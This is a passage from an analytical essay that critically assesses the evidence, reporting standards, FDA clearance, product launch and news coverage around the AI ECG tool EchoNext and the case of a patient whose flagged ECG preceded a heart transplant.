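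*Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, October 2026) combines these two trials with one from Nigeria. Across the three trials, alerts increased new diagnoses by an estimated 36% (95% confidence interval 12% to 64%). Hospitals would have to screen about 204 people to diagnose one extra patient.

The Nigerian trial adds little to the case for alerts. It tested an AI stethoscope and an AI-read ECG in 1,232 pregnant women and new mothers. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, a review, reports that 4.1% of the screened group had a weak heart, compared with 2.0% of the others. But everyone in the screened group had an echo at the start, whatever the AI predicted, and scanning everyone will find more disease even without AI.

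Ahmed and colleagues also rate the certainty of their main result inconsistently, as high in the text but low in the table. They gave the low rating partly because doctors knew which patients had alerts. That seems a little harsh, since an echo measures the ejection fraction fairly objectively, but a high rating is too generous for three such different trials.

### Trials that counted deaths

More diagnoses don't necessarily mean fewer deaths. Some patients have a slightly weak heart that would never have harmed them, and a diagnosis brings them only worry, tests and pills. Doctors call this overdiagnosis. Early diagnosis can also make patients seem to live longer when they don't, which is called lead-time bias. If a man would die in 2030 whatever his doctors did, diagnosing him in 2026 instead of 2028 would increase his survival after diagnosis from two years to four, but he would still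 die at the same time. Researchers can avoid this bias by counting deaths from the day of the ECG in both groups.

They rarely do this in screening trials because it takes so many patients. A standard formula gives a rough idea of the size:

patients per group ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients in the two groups who have the outcome, and 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If echoes for flagged patients raised the share with a new diagnosis from 20% to 30%, a trial would need about 290 patients in each group to detect the increase. If the echoes cut deaths from 5% to 4%, it would need about 6,700 in each group to detect the drop. With 9% of patients flagged, the researchers would have to screen roughly 150,000 people to find enough patients for the larger trial.

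One trial has found that an ECG alert reduced deaths, but its software predicted death rather than detecting a particular disease. Lin and colleagues published the trial in 2024, and the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* gives the main results. Among 15,965 patients in Taiwan, 3.6% died within 90 days when their doctors received the AI's report and warnings, compared with 4.3% when they didn't, or about one death prevented for every 143 patients. The benefit was mainly in patients the software classified as high-risk, whose risk of death fell by 31%.

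That trial is the strongest evidence that software reading an ECG can save lives. But by the formula above, a trial would need about 12,000 patients per group to reliably detect a difference this small, and this one had about 8,000. When a trial is too small to detect an effect reliably, a positive result tends to overstate the benefit. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% of the alert group died of heart disease, compared with 2.4% of the other group. This twelvefold difference is hard to believe and is probably based on few deaths. Several of the researchers also have a financial interest in the software.

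Another Taiwanese trial, ARISE, used AI to spot heart attacks that need an urgent procedure to open a blocked artery. The alerts cut the typical time from arrival to the procedure from 96 minutes to 82, and *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* reports that the odds of dying from heart disease were 27% lower. Alerts are most likely to save lives in cases like this, where doctors know exactly what to do and need to act quickly. A patient whom EchoNext flags still needs a scan, a diagnosis and often years of treatment, and something can go wrong at any of those stages.

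Patients can go untreated even after an echo has found the problem. In the DETECT-AS trial, researchers emailed doctors when an echo showed a severely narrowed aortic valve. More of the older patients then had the valve replaced and survived, according to *Electronic Provider Notifications Increase Lifesaving Valve Replacement by More Than 50%* (2026), a press release from SCAI, a society of heart specialists. The ALERT trial used AI to check echo results for serious valve disease, and its alerts raised the odds of a valve procedure by 40%, according to Cardiovascular Business' *AI-powered EHR alerts make a world of difference for cardiologists, heart patients*. These trials suggest that a hospital might help some patients more by acting on the echoes it already has than by ordering new ones.

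Abbaoui and colleagues conclude that the lack of proven benefit "precludes recommendation for widespread implementation" of AI screening of ECGs. Their review, which Elias co-wrote, appeared in May 2026, a month before the article about Quiros. They describe the trial results inconsistently, writing in one place that the trials showed no improvement in deaths, hospital stays or the use of heart failure drugs, and in another that data on these outcomes are absent. The second statement is more accurate, at least for deaths, because the trials were too small or too short to rule out a worthwhile benefit.

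The review also cites estimates that screening costs about $28,000 to $43,000 for each additional year of healthy life, which many US health economists would consider good value. But those figures come from models, and screening is good value only if earlier diagnosis lengthens or improves lives.

### What follow-up requires

Calling a patient back for a scan is harder than raising an alert. If the scan finds disease, a doctor has to take over the patient's care. Many people use the emergency department because they have no regular doctor, so there may be nobody to do this.

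Patients seem willing to return for a scan that AI recommends. Before Quiros's visit, Peck, Tabuena and colleagues (2026), in *Patient and Clinician Perceptions of a Deep Learning Model for Automated Screening*, surveyed 102 emergency patients and 52 emergency clinicians about EchoNext at one city hospital. The researchers included Elias, Poterucha and Daniels. Of the patients, 84% were comfortable with the hospital contacting them after their visit to arrange such a scan. The share who were comfortable with AI looking for heart disease rose from 72% to 94% if a doctor also reviewed its recommendation.

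Those answers may not apply well to the people EchoNext would flag. The patients surveyed had come in with non-urgent problems, and their median age was 34, so more than half were too young for CACTUS. Some people who approve of a phone call in a survey might also not take a day off work for a scan once they feel better.

The clinicians were more cautious. Although 85% thought the software would reduce missed diagnoses, only 63% were confident that it would improve patients' outcomes, which is sensible given the trials. Nearly all (95%) were concerned about follow-up, and 86% about legal liability. A doctor who discharges a flagged patient could have to explain in court why nobody acted on the flag. If the flag goes to a separate team, as Daniels planned, the emergency doctor may never see it, and the hospital has to decide who is responsible for the patient until the scan.

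## What the report disclosed and what journals require

Prasad is right that the article should have named the raised cardiac marker and given its level. Two earlier reports of AI-read ECGs did both, and doing so takes only a few words. His wider criticism of Nature Medicine is weaker, because the article seems to have appeared in a short format with looser rules than an ordinary case report, and the cancer trial that the journal retracted in the same week had very different problems.

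### What a case report should contain

Doctors publish case reports because a single patient can reveal something new, such as an unexpected side effect or an unusual form of a familiar disease. A case report has no comparison group, so readers have to judge the authors' explanation from the details of the illness. Readers may miss another explanation if the authors leave out a detail that points to it.

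To make such reports more complete, a group of 27 people agreed on CARE (from "case report"), a checklist of 13 items. According to *The CARE guidelines*, the paper that introduced it, they also wanted researchers to be able to combine information from many reports. The table covers the items in the CARE (2013) checklist that bear on the dispute and omits others, such as the title and key words. A detail counts as reported if it appears in the hospital's summary of the case or in someone's discussion of the article.

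| What CARE asks for | Status | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline of the illness and care | Partly reported | Four days of symptoms; transplant six months after diagnosis. Nobody says when a person first read the flag |
| Medical and family history | Partly reported | Tobacco use, wildfire smoke, LMNA variant. Family history unknown |
| Examination findings | Partly reported | Fast heartbeat, reduced breath sounds. Neck veins and legs unknown |
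| Laboratory tests | Partly reported | Marker "mildly increased"; its name and level said to be missing |
| Imaging | Partly reported | Echo shown; chest X-ray described as normal, but the image said to be missing |
| Other diagnoses considered | Unknown | Asthma was the doctors' conclusion; nobody lists the alternatives |
| Treatment, with doses and changes | Partly reported | Drugs, pump and transplant. Doses unknown |
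| Strengths and limitations | Unknown | |
| Patient's perspective | Unknown | |
| Informed consent | Unknown | |

Prasad asks for all laboratory values and all raw images, which is more than CARE calls for. Under CARE, authors should describe the diagnostic methods and the important findings, so a report could comply by stating that the X-ray was normal, without printing it. But a raised marker of heart injury is an important finding in a report about heart disease that doctors missed, so it should be reported under CARE.

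Prasad's complaint about the examination is harder to assess because he doesn't make clear whether the article describes Quiros's neck veins and legs as normal or doesn't mention them. Only leaving them out would be a gap under CARE.

The patient's perspective could have added a useful fact to the article. Quiros told Kolata about coughing up blood, which NewYork-Presbyterian doesn't mention. A few sentences from Quiros would have let readers compare his memory of the illness with the doctors' account.

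Quiros evidently cooperated with the Times, so he probably didn't object to its article. But that doesn't mean he agreed to take part in a trial. Nobody has said whether the researchers asked him before EchoNext read his ECG, or whether an ethics committee waived the need for his consent, as committees sometimes do when the risk is low.

Hartman and colleagues may not have had to follow CARE. Manusights, a company that sells manuscript checks to researchers, summarises the journal's rules in *Nature Medicine Formatting Requirements*. The summary lists the checklists that the journal expects for randomised trials, observational studies, prediction models and several other kinds of research. CARE isn't among them, and the summary doesn't list case reports as an article format.

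### A short format, and possibly peer review

On Code & Cure, Laura Hagopian calls the report a "correspondence article", while NewYork-Presbyterian calls it a "peer-reviewed case". A Correspondence is a short contribution, usually a comment or point of view. Both descriptions could be right, because editors often decide case by case whether to send a Correspondence to outside reviewers. The hospital doesn't say who reviewed this one or what they checked.

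Peer review couldn't have settled Prasad's suspicion about the clinical notes, because reviewers normally see the manuscript and not the patient's chart. They could have asked whether Quiros's legs were swollen, but they couldn't have checked the answer.

Manusights reports that a Correspondence has no abstract and may not contain new research data. This article doesn't clearly comply with the rule on data, because Quiros took part in a trial whose results are unpublished. The editors may have regarded one patient's story as an illustration rather than data. The rule could explain why a Correspondence would omit, say, how many other patients SAGE had flagged and how many of them turned out to be ill. It doesn't easily explain why this one could include an echo but not a blood result.

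Lack of space is a better defence, though the exact limit for a Correspondence is uncertain. Another Manusights guide, *How to avoid desk rejection at Nature Medicine*, gives a maximum of 1,000 words, two figures or tables, and ten references. The company's formatting page, which it checked against the journal's website in October 2026, gives no limit for this type of article.

If the limit is 1,000 words, the authors had to fit in Quiros's illness, the software, the trial and two other patients whose treatment they present as firsts. They could hardly have included every drug dose or a full discussion of the other diagnoses. A two-figure limit might also explain the missing X-ray, if the ECG and the echo took up both figures, although authors often combine several images in one.

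A word limit doesn't explain why the marker level is missing. The phrase "mildly increased marker of cardiac injury" is six words long, and an invented result in the usual style, "troponin T 24 ng/L (normal below 10)", is seven. The hospital's web page has no such limit and still uses the vague phrase. The article appears to use it too, since a reader quotes it in a comment under Prasad's post.

The EQUATOR Network's *The CARE reporting checklist* says authors can also put details in a table or a supplement, and should explain why they left an item out. It isn't clear whether Nature Medicine allows supplements with a Correspondence, but the authors could have published the value elsewhere and still can.

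They may have thought the exact level didn't matter in an article about software. That would be a little surprising, because one of them, Brock Daniels, is an emergency physician and would know how much depends on it. Doctors who write about a diagnosis their own hospital missed may also worry about embarrassing colleagues or encouraging a lawsuit, but there is no evidence that this influenced the article.

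### Earlier reports of AI-read ECGs

Doctors at the Mayo Clinic have published at least two cases in which AI read a patient's ECG. *Diagnosis and treatment of new heart failure with reduced ejection fraction* (Harmon, Witt and colleagues, 2021) describes a 41-year-old man with severe obesity. His legs and abdomen had swollen over four days, and he was short of breath. A scan suggested liver disease, which can also cause swelling. His troponin was 85 nanograms per litre (upper limit of normal 15) and barely changed on repeat testing. His NT-proBNP was 2,845 picograms per millilitre (upper limit of normal 51).

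The doctors admitted him and gave him drugs to remove the fluid. They suspected heart failure, took a second ECG and then opened the AI's results. The software gave probabilities of 97.88% and 98.67% that his ejection fraction was low. An echo the next day measured it at 41%. Four months later, after heart failure drugs and a large weight loss, it had risen to 55%.

Harmon and colleagues write that the AI "greatly assisted" the diagnosis, but their own results suggest it added little. The man's NT-proBNP was more than 50 times the limit, his doctors already suspected heart failure, and doctors who suspect heart failure normally order an echo. Readers can check this claim because the report includes the test results and the order of events, but nobody can check the importance of Quiros's marker in the same way.

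Harmon and colleagues also state that the patient consented and that they followed the CARE guidelines, but they didn't follow them completely. Their title lacks the words "case report", the first item on the CARE list, and the report doesn't include the patient's own view of his treatment.

The second report, *Artificial Intelligence Assists in the Early Identification of Cardiac Amyloidosis* (Kenyon, Pereyra Pietri and colleagues, 2024), described a 69-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation who had been breathless and tired for three weeks. Another Mayo Clinic model gave a 93.1% probability of amyloidosis, a rare disease in which abnormal protein builds up in organs such as the heart. A heart MRI supported the diagnosis. A first biopsy of fatty tissue was negative, but a second biopsy and a bone marrow sample confirmed the disease, and she started chemotherapy.

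One sentence in this report covers the signs that Prasad wonders about in Quiros's case. The woman had swollen ankles, distended neck veins and crackles at the bases of both lungs. A figure also shows a result unfavorable to the software. The AI gave an 89% probability of a low ejection fraction, but the echocardiogram found a normal one, at 55%. The report doesn't discuss the mismatch.

| Detail | Harmon and colleagues | Kenyon and colleagues | Public accounts of Quiros's case |
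|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score | 97.88% and 98.67% | 93.1% | "High risk", without a number |
| Cut-off for a flag | Mentioned, without a number | 48.5% | Unknown |
| Point at which doctors saw the AI's result | After they suspected heart failure | Before a scan found a clot in her heart | Unknown |
| Troponin, ng/L | 85 (limit 15) | 24 (limit 10) | Unnamed marker, "mildly increased" |
| NT-proBNP, pg/mL | 2,845 (limit 51) | 2,609 (limit 540) | No mention |

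### The claim to be first

The Mayo Clinic cases don't contradict Hartman and colleagues' claim that Quiros's transplant was the first to follow detection by AI, because neither patient had a transplant. But "first reported" would be safer than "first". Hospitals had been using AI to read ECGs for years before Quiros fell ill, and an earlier patient flagged by the software may have had a transplant that no one reported.

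In his interview with ColumbiaDoctors, Elias made the much broader claim that Quiros and the two patients with valve disease were the first people diagnosed with structural heart disease because of an AI reading of an ECG. That is wrong if he meant any AI and not just EchoNext. AI alerts had already led to such diagnoses in the EAGLE trial, published in 2021. The woman with amyloidosis is another earlier example, and a fairly convincing one, since her doctors say her symptoms alone wouldn't have made them look for the disease.

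Elias's company also calls the article the first peer-reviewed account of its kind (Shryock, 2026, *FDA-cleared AI tool flags hidden heart disease from a standard ECG*). This is true only if "its kind" means accounts involving transplants.

### What a report about AI should add

CARE dates from 2013 and has no item for software. To learn about EchoNext from Quiros's case, a reader would need several facts that CARE doesn't cover.

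The report omits the version of EchoNext that analyzed Quiros's ECG. The analysis took place in February 2025, five months before the main study of the model appeared and 16 months before the company announced FDA clearance. The developers may have changed the model or its cut-off in that time. Without the version, readers can't tell which of the published error rates apply to the software that flagged him.

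They would also need the score and the cut-off. A score just above the cut-off would mean that EchoNext had nearly missed a man whose heart was pumping out a tenth of its blood. A score close to the maximum would be much better evidence that it detects severe disease reliably.

Even a precise score can mislead, as EchoNext-Mini's did for individual diseases, if readers don't know how the developers trained the model. Kenyon and colleagues report that 60% of the patients used to train the amyloidosis model had the disease, which is far more than in any emergency department. Suppose that the score was accurate for that group, and that 1% of patients like the woman in their report have amyloidosis (an invented figure). Her score of 93.1% corresponds to odds of 0.931 ÷ 0.069, or 13.5. Dividing by the odds in the training group, 0.60 ÷ 0.40 or 1.5, gives 9, which is how much the ECG should raise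 the odds of disease. The calculation for her is then:

odds of amyloidosis = (0.01 ÷ 0.99) × 9 ≈ 0.09

That is a probability of about 8%, which is far below 93.1% but still high enough to justify more tests for a disease that can kill within months.

Finally, a report should include who saw the alert and when. At the Mayo Clinic, a doctor had to choose to click on the AI function to get the amyloidosis prediction. In the SAGE trial, the software checked the ECGs automatically. An automatic flag is better evidence that AI can find disease nobody suspects, provided that the doctors hadn't already arranged a scan. The Nature Medicine report could have covered this for Quiros in one sentence, by giving the times when EchoNext flagged the ECG, when a person first read the flag, when somebody called him and when he had the echo.

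### The retracted cancer trial

Prasad supports his criticism of the journal's editors by citing another paper, which he says any good review would have caught. The paper reported LungTIME-C01, a trial of 210 people with advanced lung cancer at Hunan Cancer Hospital in China. The patients received chemotherapy and a drug that helps the immune system attack tumours. One group had the first four rounds of treatment before 3 p.m. and the other had them later in the day.

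According to Fierce Pharma's *Nature retracts provocative PD-1 study that tied lung cancer survival to treatment*, patients in the early group typically lived 28 months, compared with 16.8 for the late group, and typically went 11.3 months before their cancer grew or they died, compared with 5.7. Nature Medicine published the trial on 2 February 2026 and added a warning on 19 February. It retracted the paper on 24 June, two days after the article about Quiros appeared, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Nature Medicine Retracts Viral Lung Cancer Timing Study After Four-Month Investigation* (2026).

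The trial's protocol was dated January 2022 but cited articles published as late as 2024. The original Chinese version also differed from the translations the researchers gave the journal. The public registry showed that they had changed the main outcomes and the rules for who could join after the trial began.

The data also looked odd. The researchers did not lose track of any patients in the first year, and no patient in either group stopped treatment because of side effects. The curve showing how many patients' cancer had grown was unusually smooth. Doctors normally discover growth at scheduled scans, which produces a curve with steps. The source data showed that the researchers had assigned almost all patients to a group on the day of treatment, which is uncommon, according to the retraction note.

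The researchers blamed administrative errors for most of the problems with the protocol and said COVID-19 had disrupted the scans. The editors wrote that they "no longer have confidence in the integrity of the results", and the corresponding authors agreed to the retraction.

Prasad is partly right about the review. A careful reviewer could have noticed that a protocol from 2022 cited articles from 2024, or looked up the changes in the registry. But some of the evidence emerged only when the journal obtained the original protocol and the source data.

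His proposal to put practising clinicians on the staff might not have helped much. Fierce Pharma reports that the physician and researcher Eric Topol at first called the trial "probably the best proof" that the timing of treatment matters. Charu Aggarwal, who leads a lung cancer practice, was cautious about the size of the benefit but wasn't surprised that nobody had stopped treatment because of side effects. A statistician, or an editor who routinely compared protocols with the registry, would probably have helped more.

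The retraction is also poor evidence about Quiros's case. The editors stopped trusting the cancer trial's data, whereas the clearest fault in the article about Quiros is a missing detail, and nobody has shown that any of its reported results is false.

### The journal's editorial on medical AI

In April 2026, two months before it published Quiros's case, Nature Medicine ran an editorial sceptical of medical AI. The editors wrote that evidence of the value of AI tools to patients, health workers and health systems "remains scarce", according to Tangermann in *Top Medical Journal Publishes Searing Article Warning Against Medical AI*. They complained that claims about clinical impact were becoming more common even though nobody had agreed on how much evidence such claims need, and warned that hospitals were often adopting AI too early.

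According to Brady, in *Nature editorial calls for scientific evidence validating medical AI*, the editors wanted AI to meet the same standard of proof as drugs, with evidence as strong as the claims made. They also said that anyone who claims AI improves how a hospital works should test whether it causes delays, extra work or harm.

The same journal then published a single success story, which is enough to support a small claim. Hartman and colleagues mainly claim that AI diagnosis can be applied in practice, and a flag that led to a correct diagnosis in a working hospital does show that. Their suggestion that AI could help most early in a disease needs much more evidence.

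The editorial is about the evidence for medical AI in general, not the details a case report should include, so it isn't enough to judge whether the article is good. An article could meet every standard in the editorial and still omit a troponin level. But if the article doesn't mention that SAGE has yet to show whether such flags help patients, the editors missed an easy chance to follow their own advice.

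## The New York Times story and the product launch

Kolata's story is fairer than Prasad's attack on it suggests. She included Mehran's view that the abnormal ECG called for an echocardiogram, and she disclosed that Elias had started a company to sell the software. But she didn't indicate how often EchoNext is wrong or mention that nobody has yet shown that its alerts lengthen lives. About a quarter of her roughly 800-word story is about the software's release to doctors, so these omissions matter more than they would in a story only about one man's illness.

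### What Kolata claimed and left out

Kolata opens by stating that AI "most likely saved" Quiros's life, without attributing the claim to anyone. Since no one has estimated his chances without the alert, "may have saved" would have been safer.

Her phrase about patterns "a human would not detect" describes what the researchers hoped EchoNext would find in the hospital system's ECGs, not what it found in Quiros's. Many readers will have missed the distinction, because two paragraphs later they learn that EchoNext flagged him, and they reach Mehran's remark only after that. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, made the phrase more prominent on 29 June by using it in the photo caption of its reprint.

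The story also contradicts itself about how sick Quiros was, which Kolata doesn't point out. In the second paragraph, he has been coughing up blood and finding it harder and harder to breathe. In the last, Elias describes an "otherwise healthy 45-year-old" with "mild shortness of breath". This much milder description is the story's best defence of the emergency doctors.

Kolata leaves out Quiros's smoking and the raised cardiac marker, although she could probably have found both in the Nature Medicine article. If she had mentioned the marker, readers would have known that two heart tests were abnormal, not one. She quotes none of the doctors who sent him home and doesn't say whether she tried to reach them.

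Kolata also quotes no critic. Prasad hadn't yet written his post, but doubts about the evidence were easy to find. In April, Futurism had covered Nature Medicine's own sceptical editorial on medical AI. In a review published in May, Elias and others had declined to recommend widespread AI screening of ECGs. Kolata could have asked him why, a month later, his company was about to offer the software to doctors across the country. He might have answered that letting interested doctors try a tool is different from screening everybody.

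### What the FDA decided

According to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026), the agency received the application for EchoNext on 2 February 2026 and cleared the software on 8 June, two weeks before the Times story. Pathway Labs applied under the name Pathwai, Inc., and listed Elias as its contact.

A 510(k) is a notice that a company sends the FDA before it sells certain devices, mostly of moderate risk. The company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Pathway Labs compared EchoNext with Viz HCM, which searches ECGs for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle. FDA approval is a separate and usually more demanding process, used mainly for the riskiest devices.

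Under FDA rules, it is misleading to present a 510(k) clearance as official approval, and the FDA cites the rule in its letter to the company. But Pathway Labs calls EchoNext "FDA-approved" in its announcement. NewYork-Presbyterian uses "FDA Approval" in a headline and "FDA clearance" in the first sentence below it. Journalists often confuse the two as well. When Kolata wrote that the FDA had "recently approved" EchoNext, she was paraphrasing Travis Zack, the chief medical officer of OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot for doctors.

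In the same paraphrase, approval meant that EchoNext was "sufficiently validated to be marketed and advertised". That is roughly right about the legal effect, but readers could take "validated" to mean that the software helps patients. In the summary that the FDA published, the company reports that EchoNext met accuracy targets set before the test. It also reports software and security checks and a trial run with 15 typical users. None of these tests followed patients to see whether an alert led to treatment or a longer life. Software could pass all of them without helping patients, for instance if doctors ignored its alerts.

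Pathway Labs and the hospital also claim too much when they call EchoNext the world's first FDA-approved AI tool for detecting high-risk structural heart disease from ECGs. Viz HCM already screened for one such disease, and the FDA had also cleared a tool from Anumana that screens ECGs for a weak heart pump (HIT Consultant, 2023). On a page for doctors, NewYork-Presbyterian makes a narrower claim that fits the record better, calling EchoNext the first cleared tool that can detect six types of structural heart disease from an ECG alone.

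### The launch and the money

On 23 June, the day after the journal article and the Times story appeared, the hospital announced the clearance. The same day, Pathway Labs announced its public launch, a partnership with OpenEvidence and $8.5 million in early funding led by the investment firms AlleyCorp and Breyer Capital.

Kolata's story included the clearance and the partnership, so she knew about both before they were announced. Companies and journals often brief reporters in advance. Authors also tend to learn beforehand when their article will appear, so a company can time its own news without help from the journal or a newspaper. The dates alone don't show that anyone coordinated the coverage.

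NewYork-Presbyterian contributed to the funding round for the company that sells the software. The hospital also treated Quiros, missed his heart failure, ran the trial that found it and employs the software's lead developer. To its credit, it disclosed the funding in its own press release, though it hasn't said how much it contributed. Kolata mentions Elias's company but not the hospital's investment, which she may not have known about the day before the announcement.

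Another of the article's authors seems to be the company's chief of staff, Jeffrey Ruhl. The FDA addressed its letter to him, and the article lists a J. A. Ruhl among its authors. None of the published descriptions of the article mentions which financial interests the authors declared.

Doctors can use EchoNext on OpenEvidence for free. Zack told TechTarget that AI could otherwise widen gaps in care, because large academic hospitals can afford tools that community practices can't. That is a good reason to give the software away, though a small practice may also find it harder to arrange the echo that a flagged patient should get.

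Unlike the system that flagged Quiros, the free version on OpenEvidence doesn't read ECGs automatically. A doctor has to submit the ECG, so someone must already be wondering about the patient's heart. The doctors in Queens might never have submitted Quiros's. Kolata mentions that doctors must submit the ECG, but doesn't explain that the free version could have missed him. Automatic reading would require a hospital to connect the software to its records. Pathway Labs says it will use the funding to expand across health systems, and in October egnite (2026), a heart-care technology company, announced a pilot with Pathway Labs and the hospital group Stamford Health.

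"Free" also refers only to what doctors pay on OpenEvidence. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, pays about $136 for an eligible AI assessment of an ECG in a hospital outpatient department, according to Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology's *HeartSciences Launches New Version of MyoVista Insights with AI-ECG* (2026). At that rate, 1,000 assessments would cost about $136,000, not including any echos. It isn't clear whether Pathway Labs' customers will be able to bill for EchoNext this way. Employer Coverage's *Two new artificial intelligence products that can improve cardiac care* (2026), a newsletter article for employers, predicts that such tools will improve outcomes but raise spending, because they find more patients who qualify for expensive treatment. The spending prediction is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that EchoNext improves outcomes.

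### How the story spread

Other outlets and organisations soon retold the case, relying mostly on Kolata's story or the press releases. The trade publisher HLTH's *Pathway Labs Raises $8.5M and Launches FDA-Approved EchoNext AI* (2026) covered both Quiros's illness and the funding news. The table compares how several accounts describe AI's part in his care.

| Account | Description of AI's part | Detail lost or changed |
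|---|---|---|
| NewYork-Presbyterian, quoting Majure | "One important link" in a chain | None about AI's part |
| Kolata, 22 June | "Most likely saved" his life | Smoking and the raised marker |
| Pathway Labs, 23 June | First transplant "due to AI detection of disease" | The inherited disease that made a transplant necessary |
| Shryock, 23 June | The same claim, attributed to the company | The inherited disease |
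| HLTH, 24 June | Flagged the ECG, which led to more tests | Elias's role as the company's founder; Mehran's opinion |
| TechTarget | Flagged him, which led to an echo | Raised marker; laboratory tests "appeared normal" |
| Columbia DBMI | "Early detection led to a life-saving heart transplant" | His disease was already advanced |
| Advisory Board, 3 August | Found signs of possible severe damage | Elias's company; his heart beat "slowly" instead of "feebly" |

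Pathway Labs made the boldest version of the claim the day after the Times story, and the hospital published Majure's modest version after the funding announcement, so the claim didn't simply grow as it passed from one outlet to the next. The phrase "first heart transplant attributable to AI-based disease detection" is Shryock's paraphrase of the company, and he clearly attributes the claim to it.

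The missing details probably misled readers more than the bold wording did. Someone who read only TechTarget would think the blood tests showed no sign of heart trouble. A reader of the Advisory Board summary wouldn't know that the cardiologist explaining why doctors need the software also sells it. That summary also described a weak, racing heart as a slow one.

NewYork-Presbyterian then used the coverage to raise money. It links to Kolata's story on a page for donors, *New York Times Features Cardiac AI Program Developed at NYP*, and invites readers to support its research. The page describes the patterns as "difficult to identify" rather than undetectable, which is milder than the story. But a reader who sees the same patient's case in a journal, a national newspaper, a university article and a fundraising page could easily mistake it for four pieces of evidence.

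### How the story measures up

The journalist Gary Schwitzer ran HealthNewsReview.org, a website whose reviewers graded more than 2,600 US health stories on ten questions, such as whether the reporter quantified the benefits and explained the harms. They found that reporters tended to exaggerate benefits and play down harms. The site closed in 2022, so it never graded Kolata's story.

The table applies the questions that matter most here. The last column comes from *Quality of information in news media reports about the effects of health* (Oxman, Larun and colleagues, 2022), which combined 18 studies of health news. Its estimates are rough; the figure for conflicts of interest, for example, could be anywhere from 7% to 49%.

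| Question | Kolata's story | Grade | Health stories that do this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the benefits in numbers? | One patient; no rate of correct flags or extra diagnoses | Not met | 53% |
| Does it cover harms? | No false alarms, missed cases or needless scans | Not met | 40% |
| Does it cover costs? | Free to doctors; Elias on the cost of scanning everyone; no prices | Partly met | 18% |
| Does it compare alternatives? | A cardiologist in a quiet office; no blood test or bedside ultrasound | Partly met | 36% |
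| Does it identify conflicts of interest? | Elias's company, but not the hospital's funding | Mostly met | 22% |
| Does it use independent sources? | Mehran, from another hospital system | Met | No estimate |

Kolata does better than most reporters on conflicts of interest. HealthNewsReview.org used a single criterion to cover conflicts of interest and independent sources, and only 52% of the stories it reviewed passed, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Implementing the ’10 criteria’ in your medical research reporting* (2019). Kolata's story would probably have passed. She also did her own interviews instead of rewriting a press release, and told readers where doctors could get the software.

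She is weakest on the evidence. She says that EchoNext is in a clinical trial but doesn't mention that the trial has no reported results yet. AHCJ warns against the "tyranny of the anecdote" in its *Statement of Principles* and asks reporters to include patients with bad outcomes as well as good ones where possible. A patient who got a worrying phone call and then had a normal echo would have balanced Quiros's story. If she couldn't find such a patient, one sentence on the false alarms in the developers' 2025 study would have helped.

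A short news story can't answer every question on a checklist, and Kolata's defenders could fairly say that she included the two facts that matter most for judging its main claim: a person could have caught the problem, and the man promoting the software profits from it. The headline is also carefully worded, with AI described as having "flagged" a heart problem, not diagnosed one.

Prasad's charge that the Times "has done a disservice" is therefore too harsh about the abnormal ECG and fairer about the rest. Kolata reported three of the five facts behind his case against the emergency doctors (Quiros's age, breathlessness and abnormal ECG), and she included Mehran's view of the ECG, which is close to Prasad's. Prasad doesn't mention Mehran, so anyone who read only his post would think the Times had accepted the hospital's account without question. But a doctor deciding whether to try EchoNext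 would have learned almost nothing from the Times story about how well it works.

Prasad wants newspapers to employ medical experts. AHCJ instead asks reporters to have independent experts examine the claims and the evidence behind them. Kolata partly did this by including Mehran's comments on Quiros's care and on what AI might do for patients, but nothing in the story suggests that anyone outside the project assessed the EchoNext studies. Even a reporter without medical training could have asked Elias how many of the people his team called back turned out to be healthy.
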